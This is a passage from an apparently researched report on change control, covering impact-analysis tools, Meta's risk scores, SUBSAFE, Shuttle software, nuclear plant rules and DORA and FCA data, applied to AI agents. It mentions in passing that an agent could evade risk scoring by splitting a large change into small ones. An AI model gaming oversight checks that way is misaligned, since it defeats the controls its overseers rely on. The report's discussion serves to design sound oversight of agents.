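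This was one project in the 1990s, and developers now have better tools for searching code. Still, analysts on other projects seem likely to predict too few effects too, because they list the ones that come to mind and making the change then reveals others. Jönsson and Lindvall recommend asking for a pessimistic estimate alongside the optimistic one, though they note that developers often find the pessimistic list too long to believe.

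### Past changes and dry runs

A tool can also learn connections from a project's history. *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2004) presented ROSE, a program that looked for files and functions developers had tended to change together. If the hospital's engineers had edited the main database's settings 20 times, and the standby's settings on 18 of those occasions, such a tool would suggest the standby's settings to anyone who edited the main database's. The tool works without any information about why the two are connected, so it can find links that an analysis of the code would miss.

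After a developer's first edit, ROSE correctly predicted 26 per cent of the other files that needed changing and 15 per cent of the exact functions or variables. In tests on eight open-source projects, Zimmermann and colleagues later found that its top three suggestions included at least one correct location more than 70 per cent of the time. ROSE was thus a useful reminder but could not supply a complete list. Because it learns from past changes, it also learns from people's omissions, so if engineers had usually forgotten the standby, ROSE would be unlikely to suggest it.

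In a dry run, a tool lists the actions it would take without carrying them out. Terraform, a program for managing cloud systems, can compare the existing configuration with the desired one and show what it would create, alter or destroy. This protects well against a command that does more than its author intended, such as a deletion that matches too many files. But the list covers only the tool's own actions, not their consequences. A dry run of the engineer's edit would show 100 becoming 300 but wouldn't warn that the standby would stop applying new data.

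### Tests of language models

How well language models predict what a change will affect has so far depended heavily on the task. They might find links that simpler tools miss, because they can read the change request, the code and the documentation together.

*LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) describes ProReFiCIA, a system that uses a language model to predict which of a project's written requirements a change will affect. On two sets of requirements, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it found 85.7 per cent of the affected ones, and a person checking its list would have had to inspect only 3.0 per cent of all the requirements. When the researchers also gave the model background knowledge about the subject, it found 95.8 per cent, and the share to inspect rose to 3.4 per cent.

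Predicting effects on code appears to be much harder. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, labelled 1,931 changed pieces of code from 263 past changes to 22 open-source Java projects. Their tool lists candidates by following dependencies in the code, then uses a language model to refine the list. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a single prompt, the tool had an F1 score of 22.4 per cent. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. A tool that found every affected piece of code would get this score if about seven in eight of its suggestions were wrong. The score rose to 27.0 per cent when the researchers accepted less exact matches between names.

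Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and the strongest current models may well do better. But a closer reading of the change itself may not help much. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025) found that GPT-5 and a smaller version of it made only slightly better predictions when shown the exact lines a developer had edited. Those lines probably reveal little about how other code depends on them.

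The gap between the two tasks may exist because related requirements often mention the same things, while two pieces of code can depend on each other without sharing a word. An agent's analysis may therefore be more reliable for policies and documents, which, like requirements, are written for people, than for the software it is changing.

### Meta's risk scores

A risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, but it does not identify what the change will affect. Meta developed its Diff Risk Score (a "diff" is Meta's word for a proposed code change) for use during code freezes, which are periods such as the Christmas shopping season when engineers may not release changes.

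Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained several versions of the score on past changes and tested them on 181,052 later ones, of which 305 had caused serious incidents. The version Meta was using at the time was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, based on factors such as the number of files changed, the author's experience and whether the same files had been involved in earlier incidents. The best new version was a language model trained on Meta's past changes and their outcomes. The table gives the share of incident-causing changes that each version would have stopped.

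| Share of changes held back | Chosen at random | Logistic regression | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model also did better in a second part of the company, even though it had not been trained on changes from that part. But without training on the outcomes of past changes, the language models did worse than the simple formula.

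Incidents are so rare that even a good risk score flags mostly harmless changes. If Meta had held back the riskiest 10 per cent of the test changes, about one in 140 of them would have caused an incident, compared with about one in 930 of the others. A reviewer could check a hundred flagged changes and find nothing wrong, while more than half of the harmful changes went through unflagged. The score has since improved. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of catching 60 per cent of incident-causing changes by flagging 10 per cent of all changes.

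The scores also outperformed experts in one comparison. Meta used to ask experienced engineers to name the folders where changes were most dangerous, and then held back any change to those folders. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, found from past data that this would have stopped 27.3 per cent of all changes and 38 per cent of those that caused outages. A statistical model that rated individual files would have caught 56 per cent of the harmful changes while stopping the same number overall, and one that rated whole changes would have caught 60.8 per cent. The experts' method was less precise because a folder contains safe files as well as dangerous ones, and even a dangerous file can receive a harmless edit.

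During its winter freeze in 2023, Meta used the model that rated whole changes. It held back 16 per cent of changes, and engineers then released about a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, engineers released 42 per cent more changes and the company had 52 per cent fewer outages. Mockus and colleagues credit the model, but there was no control group, and other things may have changed at Meta between the two winters. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that the company has since eliminated major code freezes. During one event in 2024, its engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, and Meta says the effect on its services was minimal.

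A risk score alone does not tell the engineer what to fix, so *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) explores whether language models can explain why a change is risky. Treating a score as advice can also lead engineers to make the wrong fix, such as removing reviewers. One of Meta's models rated a change as riskier when more people reviewed it, presumably because engineers ask for more reviewers when a change worries them.

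An organisation needs to adjust these scores somewhat before applying them to agents. An author's experience is a sensible predictor for people, but much of an agent's experience may predate its latest change of model. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, avoids this problem by using only the content of the change, and reports that this content carries useful information about risk. An agent could also lower its scores by splitting a large change into small ones, so the software should score related changes together as well as individually. The hospital's connection limit is also a problem because it is a setting, not code. Meta said in 2025 that configuration changes were another large cause of its incidents, but that its models for predicting their risk were at an earlier stage.

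### Dependencies that nobody recorded

A hospital pharmacist might have a small program on an office computer that connects to the appointments database on Friday and copies Monday's list early on Monday. If the database restarts on Sunday night, the program loses its connection and the pharmacy has no list. Nobody has ever restarted the database on a Sunday, so the program has always worked, and the engineers do not know it exists.

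Every method of impact analysis would miss the effect on the pharmacist's program. The dependency records contain no link between the program and the database, and no past change involved both. A dry run would list only the edits and restarts. A language model could read all the hospital's documentation without finding any mention of the program. A risk score might rate the change as dangerous for some other reason, but nobody would know from the score to call the pharmacy.

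Jönsson and Lindvall observe that most automatic methods assume complete information, while companies often have outdated models of their systems and only partial records of the links. Developers in one study said they trusted source code because it was always up to date, but even code can hide a dependency if the program chooses which component to use only while running. Small gaps also compound along a chain of links. If an organisation has recorded 90 per cent of its links, and the gaps are scattered at random, it will find an effect three steps away along a single path only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

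The hospital could find some of the links missing from its records by monitoring the system in use. A list of the programs that connected to the database over a weekend would have included the pharmacist's, and an agent could collect such a list before every restart. After an unexpected effect, somebody should add the missing link to the records so that it is not overlooked again. A tested rollback and a gradual release offer more protection against the remaining unknown effects than further analysis does. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, for example, reached millions of computers before the company could withdraw it.

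### Can an agent analyse its own change?

An agent that proposes a change has usually just read the relevant code and settings, so its analysis of the effects is useful. But the analysis is not an independent check, because whatever made the agent overlook an effect when planning the change will probably make it overlook the same effect again. If an agent misses an important effect in 20 per cent of its changes, a second check that also misses 20 per cent, but for unrelated reasons, would leave 4 per cent of changes with an undetected effect, while a check that misses the same effects as the agent would leave all 20 per cent.

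The developers at Ericsson were also analysing their own future work, and they missed two-thirds of it. Boeing's change board dealt with this by asking every affected department to review a proposal, which brought in people who knew different things. The equivalent for an agent is a check that uses different information from the agent's.

At Meta, most AI-written changes that merge without human review must first pass fixed rules, the risk score and a separate reviewing agent, according to Adams and colleagues. The agent that wrote a change does not decide whether it is safe. To pass the risk score, a change must rank in the safest half if it comes from an automated task with a good record, and in the safest fifth if it comes from another automated source. The score is probably the more independent of the two AI checks because it was trained on which past changes caused incidents. The reviewing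 agent is another language model reading the same code, so it may miss the mistakes the first agent made.

The dependency algorithm can also provide an independent check, but only if the agent did not supply the links. If the agent omits the standby when it records the database's dependencies, the standby will be missing from the list of expected effects even though the algorithm worked correctly. The control software should therefore take links from the running systems where it can, and let the agent add items to the list but never remove them.

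Software can score an agent's predictions more easily than an engineer's. After each change, the control software can compare the effects the agent predicted with those that monitoring detected. Lindvall and Sandahl needed four years to show that a group of developers underestimated the impact of changes. An agent that makes hundreds of changes a day could produce a comparable record within weeks, although the record would omit any effects that monitoring missed.

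## Programmes where strict change control went with good safety records

Engineers overlook many of the effects of their own changes, so even a careful change board will sometimes approve a harmful change. Three American programmes have combined strict change control with good safety records over decades: the Navy's submarine safety programme, the Space Shuttle's flight software, and the regulation of changes to nuclear power plants. Each also had other advantages that might explain its record.

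### SUBSAFE and the Navy's submarines

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly why, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last maintenance period the shipyard tested 145 of them, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship, and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints would have been faulty. At least one probably gave way and flooded the engine room. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes needed to empty the ballast tanks.

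Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow purpose of keeping water out of submarines and helping them recover from flooding. Engineers identify every structure, system and component that matters for this purpose, and the programme's rules apply only to those. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

Inside the boundary, the Navy accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, which means signed records that workers make as they do the work, such as weld forms and test results. Sullivan told Congress that "without objective quality evidence there is no basis for certification," however good the work was. An independent reviewer checks the evidence, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine.

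A procedure called re-entry control applies whenever anyone works inside the boundary of a certified submarine. The paperwork identifies the job and the standard it must meet, and the people who authorise, perform and certify the work must all sign it. In effect, the paperwork is a change request that stays open until evidence shows that the submarine is back at its baseline.

The Navy also carries out two kinds of audit. One checks the evidence for a particular submarine and inspects a sample of its equipment. The other examines whether a shipyard or office, including the Navy's own headquarters, can do certifiable work. Before a submarine goes to sea, the programme manager, the engineers responsible for technical standards and the safety office can each stop its certification.

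According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, has since repeated that no certified submarine has ever been lost.

At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so the improvement is much too large to be chance. But 13 of the 16 earlier losses happened before the end of the Second World War, when submarines were far more primitive. Between the war and SUBSAFE the Navy lost three: Cochino after battery explosions in 1949, Stickleback after a collision in 1958, and Thresher. Only Thresher's loss was clearly the kind SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. If such losses happened at random, once every 18 years on average, the Navy would have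 had an 11 per cent chance of suffering none in the next 40 years even if it had changed nothing. The once-in-18-years figure is unreliable, because it rests on a single sinking and the period was chosen to end in 1963 because of that sinking.

The loss of Scorpion, which was uncertified, is also weak evidence for SUBSAFE, even though the certified submarines survived. It would be more useful if flooding through a bad joint had sunk Scorpion, but Sullivan said that SUBSAFE would not have addressed the likely causes. SUBSAFE introduced new design requirements alongside change control, so even if it saved submarines, better equipment may be part of the reason.

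In the mid-1980s the Navy's audits found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and a senior review found complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals and had become lax about the submarines' configuration. No submarine sank during this period, so anyone who judged SUBSAFE only by its losses would have missed the decline.

### The Space Shuttle's flight software

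The Space Shuttle needed active control during ascent and descent, and its main flight program, about 400,000 lines of code, provided or assisted that control. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes how NASA managed changes to the program. A change board, on which NASA's safety office had a vote, ranked and evaluated every change request and every reported error. A higher board gave final approval. NASA grouped the changes into about one release a year, and each release took up to 28 months to develop.

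The developers wrote detailed specifications before any code. Software safety expert Nancy Leveson considers this one of the main reasons for their success, according to her 2020 report for the Institute for Security and Technology. After IBM delivered a release, NASA spent another six to nine months testing it and training crews, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996).

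IBM recorded each change, the lines it affected and the reason for it. For each fault, it also recorded how long the fault had existed and why nobody had found it sooner. After removing a fault, the developers looked for its root cause, corrected the weakness in their procedures that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. A board that approved changes without this follow-up would have prevented fewer errors.

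By IBM's own measures, its checks found about 80 per cent of the errors in a release before building it and 98 per cent before first releasing it. These percentages include only errors that somebody eventually found. Between 1981 and the 1993 report, engineers recorded 16 errors in released versions that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. Eight were in software that flew, but none took effect in flight. Twelve less serious errors did take effect in flight, and three of those threatened the mission. One flight in 1992 carried 50 waivers for known conditions in the software. Three of the waivers were for potentially fatal errors that NASA's procedures or assumptions supposedly ruled out.

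The software's good record owed something to luck. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), a review by a former tester of the software, describes a fault that flew on at least 24 missions. If a second main engine had failed during a particular 1.5-second window in an emergency, the Shuttle could have fired its small steering jets with no fuel reaching them, and switching to the backup software would not have helped. An audit after an early flight should have caught the fault, but the auditors apparently looked at the relevant variable and explained it away. When NASA lost Challenger in 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the flight program still contained more than 300 errors that engineers found over the next 25 years.

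Orr also describes a small change that went wrong. In 1982 developers converted a fixed number, 0.05, into a value that could be set for each mission. Somebody supplied it in the wrong units, so the software received 1.61. The change looked so simple that the developers inspected the code but didn't test it before release. The error would have affected every emergency of a certain type, but crew training exposed it before the software flew.

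The software cost well over $100 million a year, including about $24 million to run a test laboratory. Neither the 1993 report nor Orr gives a cost per change, but we can estimate it roughly. The releases of 1990 and 1991 changed 60,000 lines in total, so at $100 million a year each changed line cost about $3,300. Including the earlier, smaller releases brings the average for 1983 to 1991 closer to $6,000, assuming the same annual budget throughout. These are averages, and much of the money would have gone on testing and maintenance even in a year with few changes.

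The procedure was also less orderly than its reputation suggests. The National Research Council committee found that people passed much of it on by word of mouth, and that NASA had assigned some important functions to the whole "flight software community" rather than to anyone in particular. In May 1992 an error in the requirements nearly forced a Shuttle crew to abandon the rescue of a satellite, and members of the community blamed one another. The committee also persuaded NASA to keep paying $3.2 million a year for independent checks of the software, which NASA had planned to drop because it thought its other procedures were mature enough.

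Some observers attribute the Shuttle software's quality to its having one customer and a narrow purpose, and to NASA caring more about quality than cost. Leveson objects, in the Institute for Security and Technology report, that other large government software projects also had a single customer and plenty of money but failed badly. She thinks the difference was that NASA kept firm control of the work, while other agencies left it to contractors. That is a fair reply to the claim that money was enough, but many of the failed projects were attempts to build or replace whole systems, whereas the Shuttle's developers spent most of three decades modifying a program that already worked. Leveson adds that the computers' limited memory helped, because it forced everyone to be selective about new functions. Even after an upgrade in 1991, the main system could store only one megabyte, according to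 SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*.

### Changes to nuclear power plants

Every US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the calculated consequences of various accidents. Since 1962 a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, has allowed plants to make some changes to what the report describes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first. Like the FDA's predetermined change control plans, the regulation sets the conditions in advance, but it defines them by a change's effect on safety instead of listing the permitted changes.

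eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, as in force in July 2026, requires approval for any change that alters the technical specifications in the plant's licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four cover more than minimal increases in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two cover changes that could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, or depart from the report's methods of calculation. Without the restriction on methods, an operator could hide an added risk by choosing a more favourable calculation.

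The plant must keep a written explanation of why each change made without approval did not need it. It must also send the Commission a summary of these changes at least every two years.

This arrangement depends on the plant matching its safety analysis report. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, an engineer, George Galatis, discovered that staff routinely moved all of one reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although the report treated moving about a third of it as normal. The case became a national scandal in 1996, and by the end of March all three of the plant's reactors were shut. Two stayed shut for more than two years, and the third never reopened. Nobody had put the practice through the change procedure, so the criteria for judging changes, however strict, had offered no protection. A configuration audit could have found the discrepancy.

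The Commission's wider reviews also showed that it and the industry had been interpreting the rule differently. Under the old wording, a plant needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read literally, that covered almost any increase, however small. The Nuclear Energy Institute's industry guide, *NEI 96-07, Revision 1* (2000), says that the disagreement reached a critical point in 1996 and led to the first changes to the regulation in over 30 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's revision, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), replaced the old test with "more than a minimal increase".

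Relaxing a rule can make sense even after a scandal about plants that did not follow their own documents, because a stated tolerance is easier to enforce than a rule too strict for anyone to apply literally. Under such a strict rule, people will decide for themselves how much deviation to tolerate, and regulators will find it hard to say when they have gone too far.

For equipment malfunctions, the new test relies mainly on judgement. The Commission changed "probability" to "likelihood" to make clear that it did not expect a calculation. Replacing one type of valve with another would normally be a minimal change if the new valve met the same requirements, but removing a promised backup would not. For radiation doses, the test is numerical. If D is the dose that the safety report predicts for an accident and R is the regulatory limit, a change may increase the dose by at most

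0.1 × (R − D).

The new dose must also stay within a lower guideline value if the Commission has set one for that accident. The Commission gave several examples, including these (a rem is a unit of radiation dose):

| Accident and people exposed | Limit (rem) | Dose before (rem) | Dose after (rem) | Largest increase allowed (rem) | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling, people at the site boundary | 300 | 50 | 70 | 25 | No |
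| Fuel handling, people at the site boundary | 300 | 25 | 65 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant, control room staff | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.1 | Yes |

The allowance shrinks as the dose approaches the limit, so a plant with little margin can raise the dose only slightly without approval. But each change is measured against the latest version of the safety report, which includes earlier changes made under the same rule, so small increases can add up. Starting from 25 rem, a plant could make one change that raised the dose to 52.5 rem and another that raised it to 75, the guideline value for a fuel-handling accident. The predicted dose would have tripled without any approval. Without the guideline value, seven maximum-size changes would use up just over half the margin between 25 and 300 rem. The remedy is to compare the total increase with an old baseline, as it is when an agent's permissions grow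 gradually.

In July 2026 the Commission proposed relaxing the rule again. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, plants could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase was minimal. They could also change some calculation methods without a review if they had an acceptable programme for checking the new ones.

The worst accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, happened in 1979, when the change control rule, 10 CFR 50.59, was 17 years old. No US commercial plant has had a comparable accident since. It is hard to credit the rule in particular, because the plants also have duplicate safety systems, thick containment buildings and resident inspectors, and the industry reformed its training after 1979. The Millstone plant had no such accident even though its change control had failed.

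### Good records without a comparison group

None of these programmes had a comparison group, such as a second fleet of submarines that the Navy maintained under looser rules. They are also well known partly because they succeeded. A fair test would compare every organisation that adopted strict change control, including any that had disasters anyway, with similar organisations that did not.

A long run without accidents can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The Shuttle flew 135 times without software causing the loss of a crew. By the 3/n rule applied earlier to an agent's harmless changes, this shows only that the risk per flight was probably below 1 in 45. Orr reports that NASA estimated the risk of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 4,400 for a late flight. Supporting that figure from the flight record alone would have taken about 13,200 flights without such a loss,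 so NASA's estimate had to rest on what its engineers knew about the software and how they had developed it.

Records of what each check caught are more informative than the absence of accidents. The independent contractor on the Shuttle, for example, found seven potentially fatal errors that the developers' own checks had missed in the software for aborted flights. NASA nevertheless granted waivers for six of them.

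In the almost five years between the Shuttle's first flight and the Challenger accident, engineers found two potentially fatal errors in software that had flown. They found five more during the 32 months when the fleet was grounded after the accident and, according to Orr, no others in the remaining 23 years of the programme. During the grounding, NASA paid for many focused audits, and work on software for a new computer led the developers to reread old code. This extra scrutiny probably found errors that the normal procedure had missed for years, but that is stronger evidence for thorough searching than for change boards.

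The evidence is therefore stronger for independent checks and audits, which found real problems that other people had missed, than for board approval. None of the three programmes tried working without board approval, so it is harder to tell whether it adds much to these checks.

### How agents' work compares

The three programmes had money, slow rates of change, stable designs and a strong safety culture. Agents' work meets these conditions only in part.

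Few organisations would spend thousands of dollars on every line an agent changes, since they use agents partly to make changes cheaply. But much of the Shuttle's strict change control would cost less today. Before the first flight, one of Orr's tests needed 18 hours of computer time, and he was allowed three hours each weekend, so a single run took six or seven weeks. A hospital can now test a change on a copy of its database in minutes, and software can record every command an agent runs. Experts' time is still expensive, and the Shuttle's team of about 275 people had far more of it than most organisations could afford.

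The difference in speed is greater, because NASA's annual releases gave engineers months to study how changes interacted, while agents might make hundreds of changes a day. An organisation can still choose to work slowly on a few critical items. SUBSAFE's boundary is probably the easiest feature to copy, because the Navy did not apply the same rules to everything on a submarine. The hospital might put patient records, backups and the agent's own permissions inside the boundary and apply looser rules to everything else.

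Some of the systems that agents modify are as stable as the Shuttle's software, which changed by about 8 per cent in its largest release up to 1991. An appointments database, for example, may keep the same basic design for a decade. But most organisations have nothing like a nuclear plant's safety analysis report, so they lack the agreed list of accidents and consequences needed to judge whether a change adds more than minimal risk. The agent is also less stable than the systems it works on, since its model may change several times during the life of one database.

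Culture is the condition that agents are least able to meet. The Navy's annual training for staff includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the people who sign for SUBSAFE work know that others will trust their lives to it. An agent can sign for work but has nothing to lose if the work is faulty, so the people who set its limits and check its work would have to maintain the culture.

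Even a strong human culture depends on keeping the right people. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, reports that the Shuttle software team had problems with morale and an unstable workforce, especially between 1993 and 1998, when the aerospace industry was consolidating. An agent that keeps nothing between tasks cannot absorb the unwritten knowledge that experienced engineers passed on to new colleagues, so its operators would have to write that knowledge down, as the 1993 committee urged NASA to do for its human staff.

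## Surveys and regulators' data on approval that became a formality

Many software companies release changes without asking a board, so researchers can compare them with companies that have one. Surveys that began in 2013 found that teams needing outside approval worked more slowly, with no sign that fewer of their changes failed. In 2021 a British regulator reported that change boards at financial firms refused very few requests, and that some had refused none in a year. These results cast doubt on whether boards stop many harmful changes, but the organisations compared may also differ in other ways.

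### Surveys of software teams

The finding about boards first appeared in Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which analysed more than 9,200 responses from technical staff. (DevOps brings together the people who develop software and the people who keep it running.) Teams performed worse if they needed approval from outsiders, such as a change board, and better if their own members reviewed each other's work. Outside approval had a "negligible effect" on the number of failed changes.

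Forsgren, Humble and Kim's *Accelerate* (2018) drew on more than 23,000 survey responses and compared four arrangements: outside approval for every change, outside approval for high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. Teams that needed outside approval for every change took longer to release finished code, released less often and restored service more slowly after a failure, but their change fail rate was no better or worse. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with performance.

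The book concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (Johnston, 2021) quotes the line approvingly on the website of a company that sells automated change controls. But "worse" here mostly means slower, because Forsgren and colleagues measured performance by lead time, release frequency and time to restore service. They left out the change fail rate because it did not vary consistently with the other three.

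The lack of a correlation between approval boards and failures is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In 2014 Puppet Labs found that no practice, including automated testing, correlated strongly with the change fail rate. Few engineers would conclude that tests catch no faults, so the same data cannot show that boards catch none.

DORA, the research programme behind these surveys, now belongs to Google Cloud. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* asked about approval again, with almost 1,000 new respondents. Those whose organisations required a board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups, which made up 12 per cent of the sample. If half of the respondents had needed such approval, about 17 per cent of that half would have been low performers, against 7 per cent of the other half. The statistical evidence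 for a link between approval and performance was weaker than for most other links in the report.

DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, but its survey could detect only large differences. Respondents chose from six bands, the lowest being 0 to 15 per cent. A team that halved its failures from 10 per cent to 5 would have given the same answer before and after. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that the sample probably covers only organisations already familiar with DevOps.

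### Why delay might make changes riskier

DORA's explanation is that approval causes delay, and delay makes releases larger. If the hospital's board met once a month, engineers who had finished 20 small changes would tend to release them together. If something broke, they would have 20 possible causes to check instead of one, plus 190 pairs of changes that might have interfered with each other. Undoing the release would also remove the changes that worked. In the 2019 data, more approvals were associated with slower work, larger and less frequent releases, and higher change fail rates, which supported this explanation.

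Part of that last link may be simple arithmetic. Suppose each of the 20 changes has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault, independently of the others. If the engineers release them one at a time, 2 per cent of releases fail. If they release all 20 together, the chance of at least one fault is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33,

so a third of releases fail, although the engineers have made no more mistakes. Larger releases do harm by making faults slower to find and disrupting more users at once, but the change fail rate measures neither of these things.

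The results in *Accelerate* also don't fit this explanation well. If boards lead to larger releases, and larger releases fail more often, teams with boards should have had a higher change fail rate, but Forsgren and colleagues found no correlation between the two. Boards may stop enough bad changes to offset the extra risk, or both effects may be small.

### The board as coordinator

DORA recommends that another team member review each change before it joins the main version of the software. This satisfies separation of duties, as long as the team's software records who wrote the change and who approved it. Automated tests and monitoring should catch many faults earlier than a board could, and automatic limits can block some changes even if the reviewer approves them. One example in the report is a limit on how much a change may add to computing costs.

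The board would stop approving individual changes and instead tell teams about each other's plans, help them improve their procedures, and settle business questions such as whether an early launch is worth the risk. At the hospital, such a board might have announced Sunday's database restart to every department, and the pharmacist might have mentioned the copying program, which no engineer on an approving board would have known about.

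DORA's current guidance still recommends that organisations identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely. It warns against putting every change through the same procedure and against adding more approvals after each failure. It also recommends making the normal procedure fast enough for emergencies, so that nobody needs a special route with fewer checks.

The advice needs some adapting for agents. A colleague on a human team has often worked on the same code, but the person reviewing an agent's change may never have seen that part of the system. Review inside the team then loses much of its advantage over review by a distant board.

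### A regulator's data on a million changes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms, whose failed changes can stop customers from paying bills or reaching their savings. For a review published in February 2021, it analysed over a million changes that a sample of firms had made in 2019, and added questionnaires and workshops. In 98.4 per cent of cases the change caused no incident, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), a law firm's summary. The remaining 1.6 per cent still amounted to 13,767 incidents. (That would be 1.6 per cent of about 860,000 changes, so the rate presumably leaves out some of the million.)

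Changes caused 7.4 per cent of the incidents that affected customers, but 24 per cent of those that firms rated as high severity. An organisation that counts incidents without weighting them by severity would therefore underestimate the harm from changes.

Major changes caused incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, more than twice the overall rate, according to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*. Workshop participants blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces. But major changes accounted for only 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents, so a board that examined only major changes would have prevented less than a fifth of the total, even if it never made a mistake.

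Emergency changes had a slightly lower rate than average, 1.5 per cent, although firms usually make them with less assurance. Simmons & Simmons report that the FCA tentatively attributed this to people being more alert to risk in an emergency and to an incident often being open already. The second explanation could be a matter of record-keeping, because staff may log further trouble under the existing incident instead of opening a new one. Emergency changes may also be small and aimed at a known fault. The difference is tiny, so it gives little reason to think that shorter checks are safer.

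The regulator also found that change advisory boards (CABs) had approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board had rejected no changes all year. The FCA, as quoted by Johnston, said this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". It suggested that boards might be acting more like flight controllers, keeping changes from colliding. If so, they were already close to the role that DORA recommends, but the firms were still relying on them to catch bad changes.

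### What a high approval rate can hide

A board may approve nearly every request because it does not review them closely, or because engineers know the board reviews requests closely and fix their worst ones before submitting them. Suppose two hospitals each plan 100 changes, and at each hospital 10 of those changes would cause harm as first drafted.

| | Careless board | Deterrent board |
|---|---|---|
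| Harmful drafts that engineers repair before submission | 0 | 6 |
| Harmful requests the board receives | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful requests it refuses | 0 | 3 |
| Harmless requests it refuses | 5 | 2 |
| Requests it approves | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful changes that go ahead | 10 | 1 |

Both boards approve 95 per cent of requests, but one hospital suffers ten times as many harmful changes as the other. If p is again the chance that a request is harmful, d the share of harmful ones that the board catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it refuses, the refusal rate is

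p × d + (1 − p) × f.

Many combinations of p, d and f give a refusal rate of 5 per cent, so d, the number that matters, cannot be determined from the rate alone.

The FCA's figures fit almost as wide a range of conclusions about how much the boards helped. Suppose that boards refused a full 10 per cent of major changes and that every one of those would have caused an incident. For every 100 requests, the boards would have prevented 10 incidents, and the 90 approved changes would have caused about 3.4 at the reported rate of 3.8 per cent. The boards would have stopped about three-quarters of the incidents. But if the changes they refused were no riskier than the rest, they did almost nothing except reduce the number of changes. A board that refused none could have helped only by deterring engineers from making risky requests or by getting them to amend their requests.

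Planting faulty requests would measure only how many a board catches. To measure how many it deters, an organisation would have to compare engineers' first drafts with what they submit. It would also have to look for changes that bypass the board, as happened before a major outage at the Swedish bank Swedbank in 2022.

The high rates at which people approve agents' actions are ambiguous in the same way. Deterrence seems a less likely explanation there, because an agent that keeps nothing between tasks has no record of the board refusing a similar request last week. Its operators could produce a similar effect by adding the reasons for past refusals to its instructions.

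### Older governance and fewer incidents

One finding of the FCA's review seems to contradict DORA. Simmons & Simmons report that firms whose governance arrangements for change were more than a year old had proportionately fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. If formal control were useless, the age of these arrangements should not matter.

The two findings may be compatible, because governance covers who is responsible for a change, how the firm manages risk and who may challenge a decision, as well as a board's approval. In its 2019 survey, DORA found that respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group. People probably understand a procedure better after using it for a year. The FCA also agreed with DORA that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had more success.

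Reverse causation could produce both findings. After a bad outage in 2018, a bank's directors might have rewritten its governance arrangements and required a board to approve every significant change, while the old systems behind the outage went on failing. In 2019 the bank would have had heavy approval, new governance and many incidents. Data from enough such banks would link heavy approval to poor performance and older governance to good performance, even if neither had any effect. DORA observes that organisations often respond to problems with releases by adding approvals.

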